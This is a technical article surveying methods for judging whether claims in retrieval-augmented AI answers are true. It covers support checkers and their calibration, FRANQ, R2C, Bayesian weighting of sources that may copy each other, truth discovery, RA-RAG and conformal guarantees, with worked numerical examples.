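Accuracy also varies widely between kinds of text, which the averages don't show. On ExpertQA, every checker in the table is only about ten points better than guessing. The single models also do poorly when checking summaries of several sentences against full-length news articles. GauntletScore improves on them most there, perhaps because it breaks a summary into parts, but it does worse than nimble-v4-max on Wikipedia citations. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, *ThinknCheck* reports 50.0% for MiniCheck-7B, which is no better than guessing. ThinknCheck's own model, which has 1 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before the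 verdict, reached 64.7%. A checker's leaderboard score may therefore not hold for an operator's library of medical papers.

A checker can be too lenient or too strict, and balanced accuracy doesn't show which. The two fast models inside GauntletScore each accept about 89% of supported claims but catch only about 67% of unsupported ones. The probability that an accepted claim is supported can't be determined from the checker's verdict alone, because it also depends on how many claims are supported to begin with. Suppose 900 claims in 1,000 are supported. The checker accepts 801 of these and 33 of the unsupported ones, so 96% of the accepted claims are supported. If only 500 in 1,000 are supported, the same checker accepts 445 of them and 165 unsupported ones, so only 73% of the accepted claims are supported.

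### Why a score of 0.9 isn't a 90% chance of truth

The scale of a raw support score depends on how the developers trained the checker, so the score is not necessarily a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. The usual remedy is to fit the scores to labelled cases. One common method, isotonic regression, finds the probabilities that come closest to the labels while never decreasing as the score increases.

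For example, suppose there are 300 labelled claims, with 100 scored at 0.7, 100 at 0.8 and 100 at 0.9, and that 60, 80 and 74 of them are supported, respectively. Because fewer claims are supported at 0.9 than at 0.8, the method pools those two groups and assigns both a probability of 0.77. A new claim with a raw score of 0.9 then gets a support probability of 0.77. The labelled cases need to resemble the new ones, for the reason shown in the 1,000-claim example.

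After this step, the figure is still a probability of support. To get a probability of truth, someone has to label the claims for truth instead, and the result can be very different. Fadeeva and colleagues tested AlignScore both ways on long answers and found an ECE of 0.05 against labels for support, which is very good, but 0.40 against labels for truth.

In this case the score was mostly too low. Only 37% of the claims written by the smallest Llama model had support in the passages, but about 94% of those that could be checked were true. The ECE for truth should have been larger than the paper reports. An ECE of 0.05 for support means that the average score was at most about 0.43, so the ECE for truth should be at least about 0.51. The two figures may come from different sets of claims. Either way, a reader who took AlignScore's score as the probability that a claim was true would have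 doubted many correct claims.

With a poor library, the error would run the other way, because a copied mistake scores as highly as a copied fact.

### Two routes to a true claim

Fadeeva and colleagues built this distinction into a method called FRANQ. It starts from the fact that a claim $c$ is either supported by the retrieved text $r$ or not, and may be true in both cases:

$$P(c \text{ true}) = P(\text{supported})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{supported}) + \bigl(1 - P(\text{supported})\bigr)\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unsupported})$$

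Suppose the support probability is 0.9, supported claims of this kind are true 95% of the time, and unsupported ones 40% of the time. The probability that the claim is true is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.855 + 0.040 = 0.895$$

This is close to the support probability only because of the numbers chosen. If supported claims were true just 70% of the time, the result would be 0.67. The formula is a standard rule of probability and always holds, so any error in the result must come from the three estimates that go into it.

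FRANQ uses AlignScore to estimate the probability that the passages support a claim. It also estimates the chance that the claim is true if supported and if unsupported, using methods that depend on the length of the answer. For a supported claim in a long answer, it uses the probability the model gave to the claim's tokens when it had the passages. For an unsupported claim, it removes the passages from the input and computes the probability of the same words again, because it assumes the claim came from the model's memory. For short answers, it uses semantic entropy if the answer is supported and the eigenvalue score if it is unsupported, because these worked best in tests. In the main version, isotonic regression then fits the estimate for supported claims to supported training claims, and the estimate for unsupported claims to unsupported ones.

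#### The test data

The test on long answers used 44 questions from RAGTruth, chosen because they had led to many unsupported claims, and 32 written by GPT-4, such as how solar power generates electricity. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were given three Wikipedia passages for each question and instructed to draw equally on the passages and their own knowledge. Most RAG systems discourage models from relying on their own knowledge, so unsupported claims were probably more common here than in practice.

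GPT-4o with web search labelled every claim for whether it was supported and whether it was true. People then rechecked all the claims it had marked false or unverifiable, which raised the accuracy of the labels for the smaller Llama model from 78% to 91%. About 9% of those labels are therefore still wrong, which is more than the 5.8% of claims labelled false. Nobody systematically rechecked the claims marked true, so many of them may be false.

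For short answers, Fadeeva and colleagues used 1,000 test questions from each of four public datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. They used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the reference answer, and excluded refusals from the analysis.

#### The results

The main measure was PR-AUC, which summarises how precisely a score picks out false claims as the user tries to catch more of them. A perfect score has a PR-AUC of 1, and a random one has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of false claims, about 0.06 for the long answers. The table compares the main version of FRANQ with the best of the other methods. These included token probabilities, the measures based on repeated answers, and XGBoost, a general learning program that Fadeeva and colleagues trained on the same signals.

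| Model | FRANQ, long answers | Best other method | FRANQ, short answers | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.173 | 0.162 | 0.711 | 0.705 |
| Llama 8B | 0.081 | 0.102 | 0.647 | 0.640 |
| Gemma (4B long, 12B short) | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0.496 | 0.474 |

On short answers, FRANQ comes first for all four models, but its lead is less than 0.01 for three of them. On long answers, it leads for two models and trails for two. Another version, which fits both estimates to all the training claims together, reached 0.150 for Gemma but only 0.043 for Llama 8B. With scores this low, every method would raise many false alarms for each false claim it caught.

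The calibration results look much better. On long answers, the main version had an ECE of 0.03, against 0.44 without the fitting step. However, when 94% of claims are true, a program that assigns 0.94 to every claim also has an ECE near zero. XGBoost, which also learned from truth labels, reached 0.05. On short answers, where errors are far more common, FRANQ's ECE was 0.07.

The evidence for treating the two cases separately is stronger than the overall scores suggest. For unsupported claims in the long answers, the probability computed without the passages separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.667. The next best method reached 0.585, and AlignScore, at 0.477, did no better than chance. This makes sense, because a support score provides little information about whether a claim is true when the passages don't address it.

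FRANQ also treats silence and contradiction as one case, because contradictions made up less than 5% of the data. Merging them could matter in a vetted library. Suppose the library has a 0.1 probability of supporting a claim, 0.8 of contradicting it and 0.1 of being silent. With the earlier figures, FRANQ's formula gives $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.455$. If contradicted claims are true only 5% of the time, a formula with a separate term for them gives $0.095 + 0.040 + 0.040 = 0.175$. The three-part formula requires enough labelled contradictions to estimate how often contradicted claims are true.

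FRANQ also takes no account of who published a passage, because its estimate of whether a supported claim is true comes from the model. Fadeeva and colleagues tested FRANQ on faulty passages by having GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of them. For this test, they replaced the estimate for supported claims with the probability the model gives a claim without seeing the passages, which worked best there. FRANQ then scored 0.813, the same as XGBoost and barely above the 0.801 that this probability scored on its own. An operator wouldn't normally know in advance that half the passages were corrupt. With a vetted library, the operator could instead use each source's track record to estimate how likely a supported claim is to be true.

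FRANQ needs little extra time or labelled data. In a timing test with Llama 3B, it added 1.7 seconds to the 2.2 seconds needed for an answer. Its performance levelled off after about 120 labelled short answers or 300 labelled claims from long ones. But the timings exclude methods that draw repeated answers, so the short-answer version may take longer.

### Does the answer survive a different search?

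A support check takes the retrieved passages as given, but search agents choose their passages over several steps. One bad query early on can lead to an answer that the final passages support but that doesn't fit the question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) presents R2C, a method that tests for this by disturbing the search.

The agent first answers the question normally. R2C then reruns the process several times, each time making one random change:

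- It rewords a search query and keeps the reasoning that led to it.
- It tells the agent that what it has found so far is unhelpful or misleading, and has it write a new query.
- It has the agent check the finished answer against a summary of the documents, and search again if the answer fails.

After the change, the agent carries on as usual until it reaches an answer. The confidence is the share of the $B$ reruns whose answer $r^b$ matches the original answer $r$:

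$$C = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[r^b = r]$$

This is a measure of stability. Like a support score, it needs fitting to labelled cases before it becomes a probability of truth.

Soudani and colleagues tested R2C on five search agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 500 questions from each of PopQA, HotpotQA and Musique, a set whose questions combine several facts. R2C's average AUROC was 0.820. The next best method, which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "true", scored 0.767. Semantic entropy scored 0.575. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, R2C averaged 0.835 and the next best method 0.742.

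R2C's reruns also retrieved more evidence, about 25 different documents per question, compared with about 16 for the best of the other rerun methods. This probably explains why R2C needs fewer reruns. With three reruns and about 700 generated tokens, it reached an AUROC of about 0.77. The other rerun methods needed ten reruns and about 1,700 tokens to do as well. The reruns can be done in parallel, so they needn't take much longer than one extra answer.

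Soudani and colleagues also used the confidence to decide when to abstain. With R2C, the decision was right 80.3% of the time on average, counting correct answers and refusals of questions that the agent would have got wrong. The next best method reached 75.4%. However, the agents were often wrong, so refusing every question can also score well. Search-R1, for example, answered only 16.0% of the Musique questions correctly, so refusing them all would have scored 84.0%, close to R2C's 84.4%. R2C was a real improvement for the same agent on PopQA, where it scored 77.0% and refusing every question would have scored 58.4%.

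R2C detects answers that depend on which texts the search happened to find. It can't detect a mistake that every text in the library repeats, because every rerun will produce the same wrong answer.

### Predicting success from the passages

Reruns take a lot of compute, and looking only at the question and the passages takes less. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to predict how useful a passage will be to a particular language model.

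To make the training data, the researchers gave the language model one passage at a time and recorded whether its answer was correct ($a$, either 0 or 1) and how strongly the passage supported that answer ($e$, from 0 to 1). The usefulness of the passage is the average, $(a + e)/2$. The small model learns to rank more useful passages above less useful ones and to predict whether the answer will be correct. For a new question, the small model scores each of the five retrieved passages, and the highest score becomes the confidence in the answer.

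Across six question sets, the source-based method had an average AUROC of 0.78 for Gemma2-9B, 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.79 for Mistral-7B. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, with 20 worked examples in the prompt, averaged 0.70, 0.78 and 0.73 respectively. Much of the advantage came from RefuNQ, a set of questions about things that don't exist. Without RefuNQ, the two methods tie at 0.80 for Llama.

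When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata ranked the training passages only by how strongly they supported the answer, AUROC fell by about 0.08 for each of the three models. The small model also needs to learn from passages that led to wrong answers.

Taking the highest score is a problem when sources conflict. If the archive entry is scored as very useful, the confidence stays high whatever the newspapers contain. The small model also isn't given the final answer, so the confidence doesn't drop if the language model writes 1932 despite the archive entry.

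The published results for the three methods come from different models and questions, so the figures in this table don't rank them.

| Method | AUROC for correct answers | Labelled cases needed | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANQ | 0.80 short, 0.64 long (Llama 3B) | About 120 to 300 | A support check, plus token probabilities or repeated answers |
| R2C | 0.82 (average of five agents) | None to compute the score | Three to ten reruns with new searches |
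| Passage usefulness | 0.78 to 0.80 (three models) | A training set for each model and question set | One pass of a small model per passage |

For a fixed library and a steady stream of similar questions, passage usefulness is probably the best value, since the operator pays for the labels once. R2C suits agents that search in several steps, and of the three only FRANQ has been tested on long answers with many claims. Methods that learn from one model's mistakes may need retraining when the operator changes models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) trained a scorer for questions about images. The scorer compares the probability of an answer with and without the retrieved text and the image. Its average AUROC was 0.88 when training and test conditions matched, but results were mixed on a different model.

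### What a commercial score measures

GauntletScore, a commercial checker from the company Genstrata, combines several judgments into one verdict. It breaks a claim into parts and asks models from different providers closed questions about each part. The score starts at even odds, and each answer multiplies the odds by a limited amount. If one supporting answer multiplied the odds by 4, they would go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. Evidence with a common origin, such as two newspaper articles known to share a source, counts only once.

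GauntletScore's rule accepts a contradiction only when two models detect it. Hobbs and Hinson chose this rule because false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. As a result, GauntletScore catches fewer unsupported claims than its strictest model does alone. When its two fast models both classified a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right in 98.7% of cases, but this agreement settled only a fifth of the claims.

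The user sees a level such as "Confirmed", "Probably true" or "Leans true", with a reason and the passages behind it. Even odds are a poor starting point if nine claims in ten are supported. A supporting answer that multiplies the odds by four would raise even odds to 4:1, or 80%, but would raise odds of 9:1 to 36:1, or 97%. The levels are therefore best read as a ranking unless someone checks how often claims at each level turn out to be true.

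If nine of an answer's ten claims are supported, a provider could give the whole answer a score of 0.9, which is the share of claims supported. The chance that the entire answer is correct may be much lower. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

GauntletScore's levels have names that refer to truth, such as "Confirmed", but the benchmark's labels recorded only whether the document supplied with each claim supported it. In normal use, GauntletScore also searches the web and public records and gives more weight to some sources than others. Hobbs and Hinson switched these functions off for the test, so the 79.5% doesn't measure how often a "Confirmed" claim is true.

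## How much should each source count, and what if sources disagree?

A support checker can show that the archive entry supports 1931 and both newspaper articles support 1932. To choose between the years, an operator also needs to know how often each source is right and how to combine their reports.

### What one report is worth

Philosophers know this as the problem of partly reliable witnesses. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, apply probability theory to it and cover scientific instruments and the senses as well as people. Their article *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, from the same year, describes a source by two numbers: the probability $p$ that it reports a claim if the claim is true, and the probability $q$ that it reports the claim if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, a report of claim $H$ changes the odds on $H$ like this:

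$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{report})}{P(\neg H \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose that the bridge opened in either 1931 or 1932 and that the two years are equally likely before anyone looks at the sources, so the odds start at 1. The archive is right 95% of the time. It would give 1931 with probability 0.95 if that were the true year and with probability 0.05 if it were not, so its report multiplies the odds on 1931 by 19. The newspapers are right 80% of the time. Each would print 1932 with probability 0.2 if the true year were 1931 and with probability 0.8 if it were 1932, so each article multiplies the odds on 1931 by 1/4. If the three reports are independent, the factors multiply:

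$$19 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{19}{16}, \qquad P(1931) = \frac{19}{19 + 16} \approx 0.54$$

Two fairly good sources almost cancel out one very good source that disagrees with them. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives the general formula for any number of equally reliable sources. The bridge example needs a separate factor for each source because the archive is more reliable than the newspapers.

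Bovens and Hartmann measure how far to trust a report by $1 - q/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the source reports a claim if it is true and $q$ is the probability that it reports the claim if it is false. If a source never reports a false claim, $q$ is 0 and its reports are certain to be true, however many true claims it misses. An archive with large gaps can therefore deserve more weight than a newspaper that covers everything, as long as the archive's entries are right.

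### When one source has copied another

The multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent. Bovens and Hartmann explain this with a murder case. One witness reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but they are weak evidence if the witnesses agreed on the story beforehand, or if all of them saw only the jacket and two inferred the rest.

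The second newspaper might have reprinted the first, or both might have taken the year from the same council notice. In either case, the two articles count as one report, so the odds on 1931 are 19/4 and its probability rises from 0.54 to 0.83.

Often nobody knows whether one paper copied the other. If the chance of copying is 50%, the probability of seeing 1932 in both papers is 0.12 if the true year is 1931 (halfway between 0.04 and 0.2) and 0.72 if it is 1932 (halfway between 0.64 and 0.8). The probability of 1931 is then 0.76, which is most of the way from the figure for independent papers to the figure for certain copying.

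The calculation also depends on how many wrong answers are possible. The last column of this table is based on the assumptions that eleven years are equally likely at the start and that a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of the ten wrong ones.

| Were the newspapers independent? | Probability of 1931, two possible years | Probability of 1931, eleven possible years |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.54 | 0.11 |
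| 50% chance that one copied | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| No, one copied | 0.83 | 0.79 |

With eleven possible years, two independent newspapers are very unlikely to report the same wrong one, so their agreement is strong evidence. Their reports raise the probability of 1932 from 0.09 to 0.89. With two possible years, it falls from 0.5 to 0.46. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, discusses this effect as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses can make an initially less plausible claim more credible than a more plausible one.

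Which column fits the bridge depends on how the errors arise. Misprints would scatter over many years. If people tend to confuse the opening with a ceremony held the year after, most errors will give 1932, and the two-year column is closer. The operator needs to know about the copying in both columns, and in the last column that knowledge determines which year ranks first.

Undetected copying causes larger errors as the number of copies grows. If ten newspapers repeat one article and the system counts them as independent, the two-year calculation gives 1931 a probability of about 1 in 55,000, when it should still be 0.83. False stories spread easily from source to source on the web. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines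 as examples of false information online.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

An operator can estimate the reliability figures of 95% and 80% by checking a sample of each source's statements, but small samples leave a lot of room for error. If 19 of 20 archive entries are right, a standard 95% interval for the archive's reliability runs from 76.4% to 99.1%. If the newspapers are independent and only two years are possible, the probability of 1931 is 0.17 at the bottom of that range and 0.87 at the top.

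Sources also provide evidence about each other. Haenni and Hartmann describe a model in which a source is either reliable, and always right, or unreliable, and picks its answer at random. With two possible years, an archive with a 90% chance of being reliable is right 95% of the time, because a random answer is right half the time. A newspaper with a 60% chance of being reliable is right 80% of the time. The bridge calculation still gives 0.54 for 1931, but it now also lowers the chance that the archive is reliable from 0.90 to 0.51, because two independent newspapers contradict it. If one newspaper copied the other, that chance falls only to 0.78.

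Truth discovery extends this idea to large collections of conflicting statements. A program guesses the true answers, scores each source by how often it matches them, gives the better sources more weight and guesses again. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) also accounts for sources that copy from each other. Shared errors are the main clue to copying, because two sources that agree on a true answer may have reached it independently.

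Suppose two newspapers are each right 80% of the time and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the newspapers were independent, they would give the same wrong answer to 0.4% of questions, compared with 20% if one always copied the other. One shared error multiplies the odds that one copied the other by 50. A shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.25, so about 18 shared right answers are as strong evidence of copying as one shared error. If only one wrong answer is likely, as with the bridge, a shared error multiplies the odds by 5.

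Spotting a shared error requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires knowing which sources are copies. Truth-discovery programs therefore estimate copying, true answers and reliability in turn until the results stop changing. They need many statements from the same pair of sources, so two articles about one bridge wouldn't be enough. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues report that copying is common in data from the Deep Web (databases that people reach through search forms). Accounting for copying makes the answers significantly more accurate, but finding them can take 10 to 100 times as long.

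*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), by researchers at Google, applied truth discovery to websites, rating each site by how accurate its facts were instead of by how many other sites linked to it. It also separated errors on a page from errors made by the program that extracted the facts, so that extraction errors would not make an accurate site look unreliable. A RAG system also needs to separate a source's errors from the model's, because the model can misread a good source.

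### Cross-checking sources in a RAG system

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a RAG system around this kind of cross-checking. Their system, RA-RAG, divides the library by source and answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents. A support checker replaces any answer that the documents don't support with "I don't know", and another model groups answers that mean the same. To estimate reliability, RA-RAG works through a set of questions for which it has no answer key:

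1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, pick the answer with the highest total weight.
3. Set the reliability $\hat{w}_i$ of each source to the share of its answers that match the picked ones, ignoring "I don't know".
4. Set the weight of each source to $v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$, where $N$ is the number of sources, and return to step 2 until the weights settle.

One test question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would start. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave the correct answer, November 2017, and the other three had no answer. A simple majority vote picks 2018. RA-RAG picked 2017 because it had estimated the reliability of the two sources that gave 2018 at 26% and 32%, and that of the source that gave 2017 at 89%. The 2018 answer therefore had a total weight of 1.48 (0.56 + 0.92), and the 2017 answer had a weight of 4.34.

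The weighted vote is simpler than the Bayesian calculation but can give a different answer. In the bridge example, the archive would get a weight of $3 \times 0.95 - 1 = 1.85$ and each newspaper 1.4, so 1932 would win by 2.8 to 1.85. In the two-year Bayesian calculation with independent newspapers, 1931 narrowly wins, because the odds in favour of a source grow steeply as it approaches 100% reliability, while RA-RAG's weights rise at a constant rate. The vote also doesn't give a probability, so an operator who wants a confidence figure still has to fit the vote totals to labelled cases.

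#### Simulated sources

Hwang and colleagues generated true and false documents for questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They distributed these among simulated sources, each with a fixed reliability and a 60% chance of covering each question. For each dataset, they used 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 to test the answers. With four to nine sources of mixed quality, RA-RAG was more accurate than majority voting and ordinary RAG, and about as accurate as a version that used the true reliabilities.

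In a harsher test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Majority voting failed once more than four sources were right only 10% of the time, while RA-RAG did much better.

Asking every source in a large library takes many model calls, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until it has four with something relevant to the question. With 1,000 sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to fewer than nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources whether or not they had anything relevant gave an accuracy of 68.9%.

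#### Real sources

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two unnamed politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, retrieved the top 20 Google News results and had GPT-4o-mini answer the question using those results. The fact-checking site PolitiFact supplied the verdicts on the politicians' claims, and the researchers checked the X account's posts themselves. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common verdict for that source.

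| Source | Claims | True share | Estimated reliability | Accuracy on single claims | Always choosing the common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 | 94.9% | 83.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 | 93.2% | 60.6% |
| Account on X | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 | 79.5% | 73.8% |

The results for the politicians are good, though news searches about famous claims probably return published fact-checks, which come close to giving the answer. PolitiFact also picks claims that seem to need checking, so 0.165 is not the share of all Politician A's statements that are true. For the account on X, whose posts were too recent for much corroboration, the method did only slightly better than calling every post true.

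Hwang and colleagues also drew samples from the posts, varying the share of true posts from 10% to 90%, and found a correlation of 0.991 between estimated and actual reliability. The correlation would be close to 1 even if the method were often wrong about individual posts. The samples reuse the same posts, so if the method confirms true posts more often than false ones, its estimate rises in almost a straight line with the share of true posts.

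### Does cross-checking reward shared mistakes?

Agreement is a poor substitute for an answer key if the sources share mistakes. This table shows the results RA-RAG's procedure would give for the archive and the two newspapers after many questions with two possible answers, assuming every source answers every question.

| Source | Actual reliability | Estimate if the newspapers are independent | Estimate if one always copies the other |
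|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 95% | 93% | 77% |
| Each newspaper | 80% | 84% | 100% |

With independent newspapers, the estimates are close and in the right order. With copying, the two newspapers win every vote, so the procedure rates them as perfect and lowers the archive's rating whenever it disagrees with them. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the newspapers get more weight in the next round.

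Sources can also make the same mistake independently because they share a common misconception, and copy detection may then wrongly flag them as copies or miss the problem. With two possible answers per question, no method can tell from agreement alone which sources are wrong. Five sources that are right 10% of the time and four that are right 90% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement as five that are right 90% of the time and four that are right 10% of the time. RA-RAG's success against a majority of bad sources therefore probably depended on those sources giving different false answers.

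It is best to combine cross-checking with a small answer key. If the operator checked twenty of the newspapers' answers, about four would be wrong, which would be enough to rule out a reliability of 100%. Most of the work could still be automatic. Hwang and colleagues also suggest using expert knowledge on specialised topics, where there are too few sources for cross-checking. A source's reliability can change, for instance if someone hacks its account, so the estimates need regular updates.

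A vetted library removes some of the worst sources, but it can make independent sources harder to find. For example, ten approved guidelines may all rely on the same few trials, and a cross-check would count their agreement as ten separate confirmations.

### Fixed ratings by type of source

An operator can avoid the problem of shared errors by rating sources in advance. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) rates sources by type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The system multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its source's rating and passes the highest-scoring documents to the model.

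These numbers only change the ranking. A blog post with a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 scores 0.40, and a journal article with a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.95 scores 0.475, so the article comes first even though it fits the question less well. The weights should not be read as probabilities, because nobody has shown that 95% of the claims in peer-reviewed articles are true or that half of those in blogs are. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon state that they chose the values from assumptions about the health field and did not learn them from data.

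They tested the ratings on 120 health documents, including ten they had written to contain misleading medical claims. Across ten questions, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 documents retrieved. For two questions, the misleading share doubled from 0.20 to 0.40, possibly because the ratings moved harmless documents of low-rated types down the ranking and misleading ones took their place.

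The researchers defined relevance by topic, not by source type, so a source rating can produce this gain in relevance only if the relevant documents in the collection come mostly from highly rated types. That may be true of this collection but not of others.

A sensitivity test varied the gap between the highest and lowest ratings, using four of the ten questions.

| Gap between highest and lowest rating | Share of relevant documents in the top five |
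|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 (the ratings above) | 0.80 |
| 0.89 | 0.80 |

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon conclude that their ratings are "not a fragile choice". But the test used four questions with five documents each, so the step from 0.50 to 0.55 is a single document. The test also did not settle whether the source types are in the right order, for example whether a government page deserves more weight than a newspaper. Labels can also be wrong, and misleading documents were harder to keep out when they were labeled as a more trusted type.

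#### Who decides, and for which topics?

Whoever writes a table of fixed ratings decides which sources are trustworthy. Someone also has to choose which sources to include in cross-checking, even though the decision about trust seems to come from the data. A published table at least gives critics specific ratings to dispute. Hwang and colleagues object that a source's reputation doesn't necessarily match its accuracy and that many sources have no reputation to go by.

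One rating per source is also too coarse. Suppose a local newspaper is right 95% of the time about current events but only 65% of the time about historical dates. If the operator checks equal numbers of both, the newspaper's rating will be 80%, which is too low for current events and too high for dates. If two independent newspapers of this kind are given the correct 65% for dates instead, the probability that the bridge opened in 1931 is 0.85 rather than 0.54. Rating each source by topic would fix this, but the operator would need enough checked claims on every topic, and even twenty leave a very wide range of plausible ratings. For most libraries, the best compromise is probably to use broad categories with plenty of checked claims, and separate ratings where error rates are known to differ.

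### When both sources are right

Everything so far assumes that only one year can be right. If the bridge opened to walkers in 1931 and to cars in 1932, all three sources may be correct. The Bayesian calculation would still divide the probability between the years, and a weighted vote would discard a correct answer. RA-RAG would also lower the rating of the outvoted source, even though it was correct.

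*Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) gives two examples of sources that only appear to conflict. In the first, one document describes a Scotch bonnet as a sea snail and another describes it as a chilli pepper, and both are right. In the second, one document gives the number of members in OPEC, the oil exporters' group, as 14 and another gives it as 15, but the first figure is for May 2017 and the second is for June 2018. A system should give both meanings of "Scotch bonnet", and for OPEC it should ask for a date or use the latest figure. If sources give different years for an event, it should choose between them only when they are describing the same event.

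The models that Park and Lee tested rarely detected conflicts between sources. They gave the models five retrieved passages plus one with a false answer, and told them to reply "conflict" if the passages disagreed. GPT-4o-mini did so for 11.5% of the conflicting cases on Natural Questions and 8.0% on TriviaQA. With ordinary instructions, the added passage made GPT-4o-mini abandon about a quarter of its correct answers on Natural Questions.

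Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built a test called RAMDocs that mixes ambiguity with errors, which they describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. Each of its 500 ambiguous questions has one to three valid answers among the documents, and one to three documents support each answer. For each question, they also added up to two documents in which they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. A question about when Michael Jordan was born, for example, might come with documents giving 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for the professor of the same name, and a made-up 1998. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones.

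The researchers also tested a remedy called MADAM-RAG, which gives each document to a separate copy of the model. Each copy answers using only its own document. Another copy summarises the answers and the reasons for them, and the first copies can then revise their answers. This process runs for up to three rounds. The table shows the share of correct responses on RAMDocs.

| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
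|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

The gains are small for a method that can need around twenty model calls per question. All three models came out in 2024, so current ones may do considerably better. A response with two of three valid answers also scores zero, so readers might find the models better than their scores suggest.

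Two further experiments with Llama 3.3 show why counting documents is a bad general rule. In the first, every document was accurate and each question had two valid answers, one supported by a single document. As Wang and colleagues added documents for the other answer, accuracy with all documents in one prompt fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to leave out the answer with less support. In the second, each valid answer had one document, and accuracy fell by 46% as the researchers added up to three documents supporting a false answer. MADAM-RAG handled the uneven support better, but it also lost accuracy as the number of false documents increased.

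A system has to work out which person or event each document describes before it weighs the sources. If five independent documents agree on the basketball player's birth year and one gives a different year, the five should count for more. But five documents about the player don't make a document about the professor any less accurate. RAMDocs tests whether a system can sort documents this way, but not whether it can use source reliability. Its false documents are altered copies of retrieved pages, so a source's track record would not reveal the change.

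For the bridge, the system would first check which opening each source describes. If the archive entry describes the opening to walkers and the newspapers describe the opening to cars, the system should give both years and calculate a probability for each. With two possible years for each opening, the probability that the bridge opened to walkers in 1931 is 0.95. The probability that it opened to cars in 1932 is 0.94 if the newspapers are independent, or 0.80 if one copied the other.

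## Can the error rate of sourced answers be guaranteed?

The probabilities calculated so far are estimates, and an operator can't be sure how far off they are. A hospital might want a guarantee, for example that at least 90% of a system's answers will contain no false claims. Conformal prediction can provide such a guarantee. It uses past labelled cases to set a threshold for new ones, and it works with any language model and any way of scoring claims. But the guarantee holds only if the past cases resemble the new ones, and meeting it can require deleting much of what the model wrote.

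### Choosing a threshold from 99 answers

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to apply the method to answers that contain several claims. Suppose an operator wants at most 10% of future answers to contain an incorrect claim. The operator collects 99 questions of the kind users ask, and the system answers them. A program splits each answer into claims and scores each claim from 0 to 1, for instance with a support checker. A person then labels every claim as correct or incorrect.

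For each of the 99 answers, the operator finds the lowest threshold that would leave only correct claims if the system deleted every claim scoring at or below it. This threshold is the score of the highest-scoring incorrect claim, or 0 if the answer has no incorrect claims. Suppose the answer about the bridge contains three claims: that it replaced a ferry (score 0.85), that it opened in 1932 (0.70) and that it cost more than planned (0.40). If only the year is wrong, the threshold is 0.70, and the system would also delete the correct claim about the cost.

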